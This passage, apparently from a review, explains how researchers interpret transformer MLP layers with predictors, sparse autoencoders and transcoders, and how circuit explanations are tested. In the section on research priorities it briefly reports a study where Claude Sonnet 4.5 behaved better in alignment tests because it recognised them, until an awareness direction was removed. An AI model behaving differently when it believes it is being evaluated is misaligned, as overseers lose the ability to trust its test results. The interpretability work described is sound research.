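# Explaining transformer MLP layers with learned predictors, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and testing whether the result is a circuit explanation

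## What an MLP layer computes and why it is hard to explain

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector of numbers, and passes those vectors through a stack of blocks to predict the next token. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which transforms each token's vector separately through a wide hidden layer with a nonlinear function.

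Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal steps, and MLP layers have been an obstacle to it from early on. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out a way of analysing transformers that much later work adopted. They mostly studied small models without MLP layers, and called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness. Researchers have since fitted simpler stand-ins to the layer: models that predict its output, sparse dictionaries of features, linear approximations, and transcoders, which replace the layer outright.

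### The residual stream

In the picture that Elhage and colleagues proposed, every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes by adding its result back in. For one block, with $x$ the stream at the start:

$$x_{mid} = x + Attn(x), \qquad x_{next} = x_{mid} + MLP(x_{mid})$$

(Attention also draws on the streams of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out. It also leaves out a normalisation step before each layer; for a fixed input, that step is close to a rescaling that one can fold into the neighbouring weights. Some models, including the Pythia family common in interpretability research, run the two layers in parallel, so that the MLP layer reads $x$ and not $x_{mid}$.)

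Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This helps analysis because one can measure how much each layer contributed. But the hidden units writing to the stream far outnumber its dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the units in the layers below outnumber the dimensions by a hundred to one.

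### What one neuron reads and writes

The plain MLP layer has two weight matrices and an activation function between them:

$$MLP(x) = W_{out} \cdot act(W_{in}x + b)$$

Each hidden unit, or neuron, has one row of $W_{in}$ and one column of $W_{out}$. The row is the neuron's reading direction, and its dot product with $x$ measures how far the stream points in that direction. The column is the neuron's writing direction, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's activation. The simplest activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

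For example, a small MLP layer might have two ReLU neurons and a two-dimensional residual stream. Neuron A has input weights (1, 1), a bias of −1 and output weights (0, 2). Neuron B has input weights (1, −1), no bias and output weights (1, 0). For the input (2, 1), A's activation is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and B's is 2 − 1 = 1. The layer's output is 2 × (0, 2) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 4), and adding this to the input changes the stream to (3, 5).

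If the input changes to (1, 2), A's activation is still 2, but B's sum is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. The output is (0, 4). As long as the same neurons stay on, this layer is a linear map plus a constant, and the difficulty comes entirely from which neurons are on. There are four possible on/off patterns with two neurons, and far too many to list with three thousand.

Most current models use a gated layer instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced the usual version, SwiGLU, which has three matrices:

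$$MLP(x) = W_{down}\,[\,SiLU(W_{gate}x) \odot W_{up}x\,]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is $z/(1+e^{-z})$, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to offset the parameters in the extra matrix, and the model still predicted held-out text better than with ReLU, with a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 (lower is better). Shazeer gives no reason for the improvement and attributes it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

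The gate makes each neuron harder to explain. The neuron now has two reading directions and one writing direction, and its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. For example, a neuron's gate might read along (1, 1) and its up-projection along (1, −1). On the input (2, 1), the gate's sum is 3, SiLU(3) is about 2.86, and the up-projection gives 1, so the activation is about 2.86. On (1, 2), the gate's sum is the same but the up-projection gives −1, so the activation is about −2.86 and the neuron subtracts its writing direction instead of adding it.

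Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the directions that neurons read and write in 12 models with gated layers, including Llama and Gemma models. In the early-middle layers, neurons more often write a direction close to one they read, which strengthens what is already in the residual stream. In later layers, neurons tend to write the opposite of a direction they read, which removes it. The comparison takes little compute because it uses only the model's weights. It describes how a neuron affects a direction, but not what the direction means.

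Even small models have many neurons to explain. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes a model with 360 million parameters, 24 layers, a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer. The model has 73,728 MLP neurons in total, and each layer has about 9.4 million MLP weights, compared with 4.2 million for attention.

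### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

A long list of neurons is hard to use as an explanation because individual neurons often don't stand for any one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and reports one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

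The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network encodes. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

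Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with two features and a single number to store them in. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the network stores the first minus the second. Applying a ReLU to this number recovers the first feature, and applying a ReLU to its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel to zero. If each is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, the ReLU readout recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear readout recovers at most 50%.

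Small networks do learn arrangements like this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They write that it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

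The hypothesis remains disputed as an account of language models, mainly because neurons can become polysemantic in other ways. Shi and colleagues point out that even when two features are orthogonal, both neurons respond to both features if the pair is rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes.

Bricken and colleagues make a different argument, which came out of failed attempts to train models without superposition. Suppose four equally likely, mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and the model has one on/off neuron. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the average loss is about 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the loss is about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though no features are in superposition.

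Some of the apparent mixing may also come from words that have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examines neurons that respond to both the lender and the riverside sense of "bank". In models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the active neurons overlapped more when the same word was used with different meanings than when different words had the same meaning. Standard metrics would count such a neuron as two unrelated concepts compressed into one, although it may only be responding to the word form.

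Superposition occurs in toy models, but nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model it accounts for. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also call superposition a hypothesis rather than an established fact, and they mention recent findings that MLP neurons are more interpretable than the early examples suggested. They add that dictionary methods can recover readable features where there is no superposition. A successful dictionary therefore doesn't confirm the hypothesis. The case for trying a dictionary doesn't depend on the hypothesis either, because the method needs activations to be roughly sums of a few directions, whatever made the neurons polysemantic.

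### Features, dictionaries and the Jacobian

In the methods that follow from this idea, a feature is one unit of a learned dictionary: a direction, plus an activation that measures how strongly it is present on a given token. Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ its activation and $b$ a constant. The dictionary usually has many more features than the vector has dimensions (theirs had up to 131,072 for 512 neurons), and training pushes most activations to zero on any one token. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that learns such a dictionary by rebuilding the vector from its few active features. The formula assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

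L0 is the average number of features active on a token. At an L0 of 30, a reader has about thirty terms to examine for each token. Lowering L0 makes the explanation shorter but generally less accurate, so a reconstruction score is hard to interpret without the corresponding L0.

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, taken at one particular input point. It describes how the layer responds to small changes around that point, not what the layer represents. For the two-neuron layer above, the Jacobian at (2, 1) has rows (1, −1) and (2, 2). At (1, 2), where neuron B is off, the rows are (0, 0) and (2, 2). The statement "the first output rises one for one with the first input" is therefore true at (2, 1) but false at (1, 2).

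One can also compute the Jacobian between features, which measures how each output feature's activation changes with each input feature's. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) does this with one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output. With 32,000 features per SAE, the full matrix has about a billion entries per token, but if 32 features are active on each side, only 1,024 entries matter.

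### Three questions about one layer

The question "What does this layer do?" combines three questions: what the layer's output represents, how the layer computes that output from its input, and what later layers do with it.

The two-neuron layer shows the difference between representation, computation and use. Suppose someone finds that the second number in its output is large whenever the text is French. This describes what the number represents, but not how the layer computes it, which is that neuron A adds both inputs and subtracts 1. Knowing both facts still isn't enough to determine how later neurons use the output. If the output is (1, 4), a later neuron that reads along (0, 1) receives 4 from this layer, while one that reads along (4, −1) receives 4 − 4 = 0, so the layer doesn't affect it.

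A network can represent information that it doesn't use. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that suitable random one-layer networks contain, in readable form, the logical AND of every pair of their inputs. A probe could find any of these ANDs, even though training didn't put them there and no later computation uses them. Shi and colleagues conclude that a useful explanation has to connect the representation, the transformation that produces it and the later computation that depends on it.

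The main tools divide up as follows.

| Tool | What it matches | Question it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor | The layer's output, or features of it, given the stream before the layer | Computation, in a weak sense: what input information is enough to predict the output | Whether the layer gets there the same way |
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation vector, given that same vector | Representation | How the layer produced the features |
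| Linear approximation, such as the Jacobian | The layer's response to small changes around one input | Computation, on that input | Other inputs and large changes |
| Transcoder | The layer's output, given its input, through a few active features | Computation, across many inputs | Whether its features correspond to the layer's own steps |

A relationship between features found on one input may not hold on others. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, imagine an analyst who finds, on one prompt, that a feature for Polish surnames before the layer switches on some feature after it. The analyst still doesn't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether there are prompts where the Polish feature is active and the later one is not. The analyst can't answer these questions in general using SAEs on either side of the layer,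 because the layer between them responds differently on each input. A transcoder is meant to supply a general rule, but it does so by substituting another network for the one under study.

Farnik and colleagues make a different distinction. In their view, a transcoder feature shows that the layer does some computation related to a concept, while a sparse Jacobian between two SAEs shows which few input features contributed to a given output feature. They regard these as different questions and know of no meaningful way to score the two methods against each other.

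None of the four tools shows by itself that the model uses what the tool finds. But an SAE or a transcoder gives researchers directions to test. They can compare a feature's writing direction with the reading directions of later units, or remove the feature and measure what changes downstream.

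## What a circuit explanation has to establish

A circuit is a small set of a model's units and connections that is claimed to carry out a stated behaviour. The units can be neurons, attention heads, whole layers or features of a learned dictionary. A common test case is indirect object identification. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) illustrates it with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". A circuit explanation would name the parts of the model that produce this answer and describe what each one contributes.

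Such an explanation combines several claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the next. They run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The output can be predicted | Low error on held-out data, compared with simple baselines and with a randomised network |
| The parts can be described | Descriptions that correctly predict when each part is active on new text |
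| The parts are causally involved | A change in the behaviour when someone changes a part's activation |
| The parts suffice, and few are superfluous | Behaviour that survives the loss of everything else, and suffers from the loss of any part |
| The stand-in works by the same steps | The same response in stand-in and model when someone changes an intermediate step |
| The account holds on inputs not used to find it | The same tests, repeated on new kinds of input |

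The claims are only roughly in order, because they don't strictly build on each other. For example, researchers can show that a neuron is causally involved without being able to describe it. They can also check any of the claims on new inputs, and a circuit that suffices for one set of prompts may not suffice for another.

### Prediction, description and causal involvement

A predictor can make no errors on a dataset and still leave out an input that the layer uses. In the two-neuron layer, the second output is 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If the two inputs are equal throughout the data, this output is 4x₁ − 2 whenever neuron A is on, so a predictor can compute it from x₁ alone. But on the input (2, 1), that predictor gives 6, while the layer gives 4. The predictor's accuracy on the data therefore doesn't show that the layer ignores x₂.

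Prediction can also succeed because the information was already in the model's input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment with BERT, an older language model, in which simple classifiers used each layer's activations to predict whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than random guessing on every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish them on any layer from classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, so random guessing was too weak a baseline.

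Descriptions have a similar problem, because a readable feature may reflect the input text rather than anything the model learned to compute. The same paper cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights.

To show that a part is causally involved, researchers intervene on it. The most common intervention is ablation, which replaces the part's activation with zero, its average or its value on another input. If the behaviour changes, the part matters to it on those inputs. That doesn't mean the part explains the behaviour, since it may matter to nearly everything the model does. If the behaviour doesn't change, the part may still be involved, because another part may have taken over its role.

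### Sufficiency, necessity and completeness

A set of parts is *sufficient* for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when we ablate everything outside the set, and *necessary* if the behaviour fails when we ablate the set.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, turned these ideas into criteria that circuit studies still use. They looked for the attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) that GPT-2 small uses on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their measure, F, was the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. F was 3.56 for the full model M, and knocking out everything outside their circuit C changed it by 0.46, or 13%. A small change means the circuit is close to sufficient on its own, a property they called faithfulness.

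They didn't think faithfulness was enough, because of what happened when they knocked out the heads that mainly copy the name to the output. Other heads took over the job. A circuit without these backup heads can score well on faithfulness while leaving out parts that the model can fall back on. So they also asked for *completeness*, which means that the circuit contains all the parts the model uses for the behaviour. Formally, for every subset K of the circuit, the difference

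$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In other words, removing the same parts from the circuit and from the full model should do the same damage. If the loss cripples the circuit but hardly affects the model, the circuit is missing something.

A circuit with 20 parts has about a million subsets, so testing all of them is rarely practical. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a version of the test that compares the circuit and the model under random ablations. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) describes another, which removes the circuit and measures how well the rest of the model does the task. If the rest still does the task well, the circuit was incomplete.

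The remaining criterion is *minimality*, meaning that every part of the circuit should be needed. This can conflict with sufficiency. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on the task. The number of heads kept doesn't explain this, because a random set of about the same size, from the same layers, did about as badly as keeping no heads. A larger set of 189 heads also failed to match the intact model, but by doing *better*, presumably because some of the omitted heads push against the right answer. By the paper's own account, the result isn't a sparse circuit.

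### Four strengths of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal" using a toy network that combines the outputs of six parts by XOR. The XOR of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so two identical parts cancel out. The inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Part 1 computes $x_2$, parts 2 and 3 both compute $x_1$, parts 4 and 5 both compute $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and part 6 is always 0. The two identical pairs cancel and part 6 has no effect, so the network's output is $x_2$.

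| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks the circuit | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

The difference matters in the circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3. Removing only part 2 or only part 3 leaves a stray $x_1$ in the output, so each looks essential. But removing both does not change the output.

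A common way to find a circuit is to check its parts one at a time and delete each one it can work without. Repeating this until no single part can be deleted gives a locally minimal circuit, which can still contain pairs of parts that could be deleted together. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit, meaning that no smaller selection of its parts works. That condition fails here, because part 1 works alone but parts 1 and 2 together don't. Finding the smallest possible circuit can require searching a huge number of combinations.

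### Two pathways to the same output

The smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output is sometimes the wrong explanation of how the model computes it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a model with one input bit, X, and two internal units, A and B, that each copy X. The output Y is 1 if either A or B is 1, so the model computes Y = X by two routes, either of which would be enough.

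There are four candidate circuits: both units, A alone, B alone, and neither. We test each one by holding every unit outside it at 0.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for X = 0 and X = 1 without any intervention show the results of the ordinary sufficiency test. Three circuits pass: A alone, B alone, and both units together. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between A and B, and no other simplicity criterion can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the model unchanged. It also rules out the circuit with both units, which is the one that describes the model.

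Intervening on single units, however, distinguishes the circuits. When X is 0, setting A to 1 makes the model output 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units matches the model in every case.

Testing necessity one unit at a time would also have been misleading. Ablating either A or B alone doesn't change the model's output, because the other unit still carries the signal, so one might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The completeness test shows that the A-only circuit is missing part of the mechanism, because removing A destroys the circuit's output but doesn't change the model's.

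A researcher who has run only the sufficiency test should report that either route is sufficient, without claiming that the network uses a particular one. In a large network, even interventions may not show which route is used, because redundant routes may operate only in some contexts and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

### How many explanations can fit

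Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of trained networks are identifiable. They trained a small MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR. They tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They also tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in all, an average of about 536 per circuit.

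They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that might implement them. They tested these with interchange interventions, replacing a unit's activation with its value on another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. (Setting A to 1 in the two-pathway model is an interchange intervention, because 1 is A's value when X is 1.) They found 159 ways of placing an algorithm in the network that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm. Interventions therefore didn't single out one explanation for this network, although they do for the two-pathway model.

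The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Preferring sparse circuits still left more than one explanation.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very little behaviour to account for. Fewer explanations should fit a network that does more. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations fell when they trained networks on several logic gates at once, although the decline was no longer significant after four gates. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model in this way, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

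*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of the problem. The first is underspecification, where many different models fit the same data. It mainly affects probes and SAEs, and restricting the form an explanation can take helps. The second is overdetermination, where the network has several routes that are each sufficient to produce the behavior, as in the two-pathway model. This mainly affects ablation studies, and more targeted interventions help. A transcoder study can have both problems because it fits a replacement for the MLP to data and then often ablates the replacement's features.

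### Inputs not used to find the circuit

A small change in the input can make a circuit stop matching the network. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in image classifiers in the standard way, by checking sampled inputs, and then used verification software to determine whether each circuit's output stayed close to the network's on every input in a small neighbourhood. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits did. Including this stricter test in the search made the circuits only slightly larger (about 16 neurons instead of 13 on handwritten digits), but each search took about ten minutes instead of a fraction of a second. This kind of verification doesn't yet scale to the largest models.

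In language models, researchers can test a circuit on other prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 across several kinds of prompt, keeping 5% of the model's connections. With one search method, a circuit found on prompts with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people. Some of this drop probably reflects how hard the three-person prompts are to explain with so small a circuit, rather than a failure to generalise, because a circuit found on those prompts scored even lower on them, at −0.85.

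### Do the steps matter if the predictions hold?

The main disagreement is over whether a stand-in must also follow the same steps as the model. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this mechanistic faithfulness and considers it the most serious concern about transcoders. Awkward SAE features may make the computation hard to follow, but Olah doesn't think they mislead anyone about what the activations contain. A transcoder can mislead people about how the model computes its output, because different algorithms can produce the same result, as sorting algorithms do. In Olah's toy example, a transcoder memorises a repeated input that the original function doesn't treat specially.

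Olah puts simplicity second to getting the mechanism right. An unnecessarily complicated explanation is harder to understand, but one with the wrong mechanism defeats its purpose. Olah also notes that a transcoder has to match the model's real activations after each layer, which leaves it less room to use a different method than if it only had to match the final answer. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, have more room. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that they can turn a computation of several steps into a sum of single steps.

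Others care about the steps only so far as they affect what people can predict or control. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic position without committing to it: if several incompatible explanations all predict the model's behaviour and help people change it, perhaps it doesn't matter that there are several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic position, but judges explanations by their predictions about interventions as well as about ordinary inputs.

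The two positions overlap, since part of Olah's concern is that a different mechanism may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and a pragmatist would care about that too. The harder case is two mechanisms that give the same output for every input. In an online discussion of cross-layer transcoders, Georg Lange gives the example of multiplying by repeated addition or by the method children learn at school, which always produce the same answer. Lange concludes that faithfulness is a stronger claim than generalisation to new inputs.

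Two methods can produce the same outputs but give different results when someone interferes with a step. To multiply 12 by 34, repeated addition adds 12 thirty-four times, while the school method adds 12 × 4 = 48 to 12 × 30 = 360. Both give 408. Skipping one addition in the first method gives 396, while skipping the tens row in the second gives 48. So anyone who plans to edit or ablate parts of a model needs to know which method it uses, even if they can already predict everything the unedited model does.

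### What different uses require

Two of the largest interpretability teams have changed what they require of an explanation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that bear directly on AI safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) attributes some of the team's slow progress in 2024 to judging SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but it was unclear what a somewhat lower error would make possible. The team now recommends proxy tasks, objective tests chosen to track progress towards the real goal. In one example, the team had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

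Their leading example of useful work is an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in alignment tests had dropped to zero because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. This required a direction with a causal effect on the behaviour, but not a circuit or an account of how the model computes the direction.

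Nanda and colleagues don't say more ambitious work is useless or should stop. One commenter on their post objected that choosing projects by expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity.

A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of models by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Another is the growing need to investigate incidents where models did something unwanted.

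These uses need different evidence. A monitor that reads a model's activations has to work on unseen inputs, but it can be useful even if nobody knows how the model produces the signal. An investigation into why a model took a particular action needs causal evidence about that case, but may not need a general rule. Completeness matters most for ruling something out. To conclude that deleting a circuit has removed a dangerous ability, researchers have to know that the model has no second route, like unit B, to the same behaviour.

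## Predicting the layer's output from its input

The weakest claim about an MLP layer is that a simpler model can predict its output. This claim is also the easiest to test. Researchers run text through the language model, record the vectors that enter and leave the layer, and fit a predictor to these pairs without changing the language model.

### Fitting and scoring a predictor

The predictor's input is usually the vector that the layer reads at one token position. Its target is either the layer's output vector or the activations of SAE features on that output. The target shouldn't be the residual stream after the layer, because the stream already contains the input. If the layer's output has 1% of the stream's variance, a predictor that assumes the layer adds nothing will miss only about 1% of the variance.

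Each token supplies one input-output pair. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) used 15,000 to 30,000 tokens per layer. Some tokens have to be kept out of the fit and used to test the predictor. GPT-2 small has 768-dimensional vectors, so a linear predictor has 769 parameters for each output coordinate (768 weights and a bias) and can fit 769 tokens perfectly without predicting others well. The held-out tokens should also come from separate passages, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context.

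The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$FVU = \frac{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the layer's output on token $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that always predicts the average scores 1. Many papers report $R^2$ instead, which is 1 − FVU.

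The two-neuron layer shows how different predictors compare. Its second output is 2 × ReLU(s), where s = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Suppose the data consist of five tokens, with s running from −2 to 2:

| | s = −2 | s = −1 | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer's output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | |
| Constant predictor | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Best linear predictor | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 0.22 |
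| One ReLU unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The linear predictor explains 78% of the variance even though it has no activation threshold. It predicts a negative output for the first token, but this layer can't produce negative outputs. If s were positive on every token, the linear predictor would predict the layer's output exactly.

The linear baseline therefore has to come first. A neural network that scored 0.20 on these data might look like a good model of the neuron but would have learned almost nothing about the threshold. A linear predictor is also easier to explain, because it applies the same weights to every token.

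The linear baseline should be the exact least-squares solution. On layer 1 of GPT-2 (counting from 0), Whipp found that a linear predictor trained by gradient descent explained only 25% of the variance after 3,000 steps, while the exact solution explained 95%. Stopping at 3,000 steps would therefore have made the layer look mostly nonlinear. The activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which makes gradient descent so slow that it would have needed about 50,000 steps to converge.

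### How much of a trained layer is linear

Whipp fitted exact linear maps to all 12 MLP layers of three small models. The variance explained ranged from 22% at layer 8 of GPT-2 to 99.6% at layer 2 of the same model. No pattern by depth held across the models. At layer 1, the linear map explained 95% of the variance in GPT-2 but only 45% in Pythia-160M, which has the same size and activation function.

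Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than set by the architecture. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, also finds that GPT-2 models are more linear than Pythia models, but thinks the difference probably comes from Pythia's parallel layers and different position encoding. Comparing the two families can't show which explanation is right, because they differ in both training and architecture.

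A predictor can also score well by predicting only a small part of the output. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 990 and ten others have a variance of 1 each. A predictor that gets the first coordinate right and learns nothing about the rest has an FVU of 0.01. Similarly, the linear map for GPT-2's layer 2 explains 99.6% of the total variance but only 16% of the variance for the median coordinate. By contrast, the linear map for layer 0 of Pythia-160M explains 92% of the total and 89% for the median coordinate. Reporting both numbers distinguishes a layer that is broadly linear from one with a single dominant linear direction.

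A good fit also does not guarantee that the model will work with the predictor in place of the layer. Whipp measured how this swap affected perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text where lower is better. In llama-160m, replacing layer 0 with a linear map that explained 96% of the variance raised perplexity by 76, from about 41. In GPT-2, the map for layer 0 explained only 79% of the variance but raised perplexity by just 2.6. In two layers of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, linear maps explained no more than 7% of the variance, yet swapping in simple predictors added only 3 to 5 to a perplexity of about 20.

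Balogh ran the same kind of swap in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Replacing one layer raised perplexity by anywhere from 0.38% in GPT-2 Large to 513% in layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one layer raised it by at most 3.7%. A small increase could mean that the layer is linear or that the model barely needs it. Replacing the layer with a constant as well would distinguish these cases.

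### What the linear map misses

The part of the output that the linear map leaves unexplained can have a simple form in small image classifiers. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) reports that quadratic functions explain well over 95% of the variance in the outputs of MLPs trained on handwritten digits.

Transformer layers have been harder to simplify. Whipp added a limited set of products of pairs of inputs to the linear map. Across 36 layers, this usually explained less than one extra percentage point of variance, and never more than 13. The layers where the linear map left the most variance unexplained didn't gain more than the others. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) tests polynomials up to degree seven in GPT-2 small. On the tokens where the linear map did worst, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the remaining variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer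 11.

Balogh interprets the layer as making on/off decisions about which tokens need nonlinear processing. In layer 11, seven neurons are on for most tokens, while an eighth neuron is on for 11% of tokens. The eighth is on for 0.5% of tokens when all seven others are on, and for 95% when none are. Removing the layer's output raised perplexity by 10% on tokens where all seven were on and by 43% on tokens where none were. An untrained GPT-2 had no such pattern, so the pattern isn't a side effect of the activation function. These results are good evidence about when the layer matters most, but they don't give a rule for what it outputs in those cases. The polynomials' failure to predict the layer's output is weak support for on/off decisions, since they would also fail if the layer had many overlapping thresholds.

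*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* found that whether a token needs the layer's nonlinearity depends on its context. A classifier that decided which tokens could use the linear map at first seemed to separate function words, such as "the", from content words. Balogh tested this by listing 221 tokens on which the linear map for one layer of GPT-2 Medium did consistently badly, then checking them in other Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared often enough to check, only 47 still belonged on the list, and for another 40 the linear map did better than the layer. Across the two samples, the correlation in how much worse the linear map did than the layer on each token was 0.04.

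### Predicting features from features

An accurate linear map between raw vectors is still hard to read because it has several hundred thousand weights. One alternative is to train an SAE on each side of the layer and predict the output features from the input features. If each output feature depends on only a few input features, the result is a list of short formulas.

An informal 2023 experiment on Pythia-70M compared four ways to predict an MLP layer's output from its input: a linear map, a linear map followed by a ReLU, a network with one hidden layer, and the same network followed by a ReLU. The final ReLU made little difference, so the main comparison is between the linear map and the network with a hidden layer.

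On average the network did better, but most features showed little difference. The experimenter counted a feature as linear if the linear map's squared error exceeded the network's by less than 0.001, after adjusting for the size of each layer's activations:

| Layer | Features counted as linear |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 96% |
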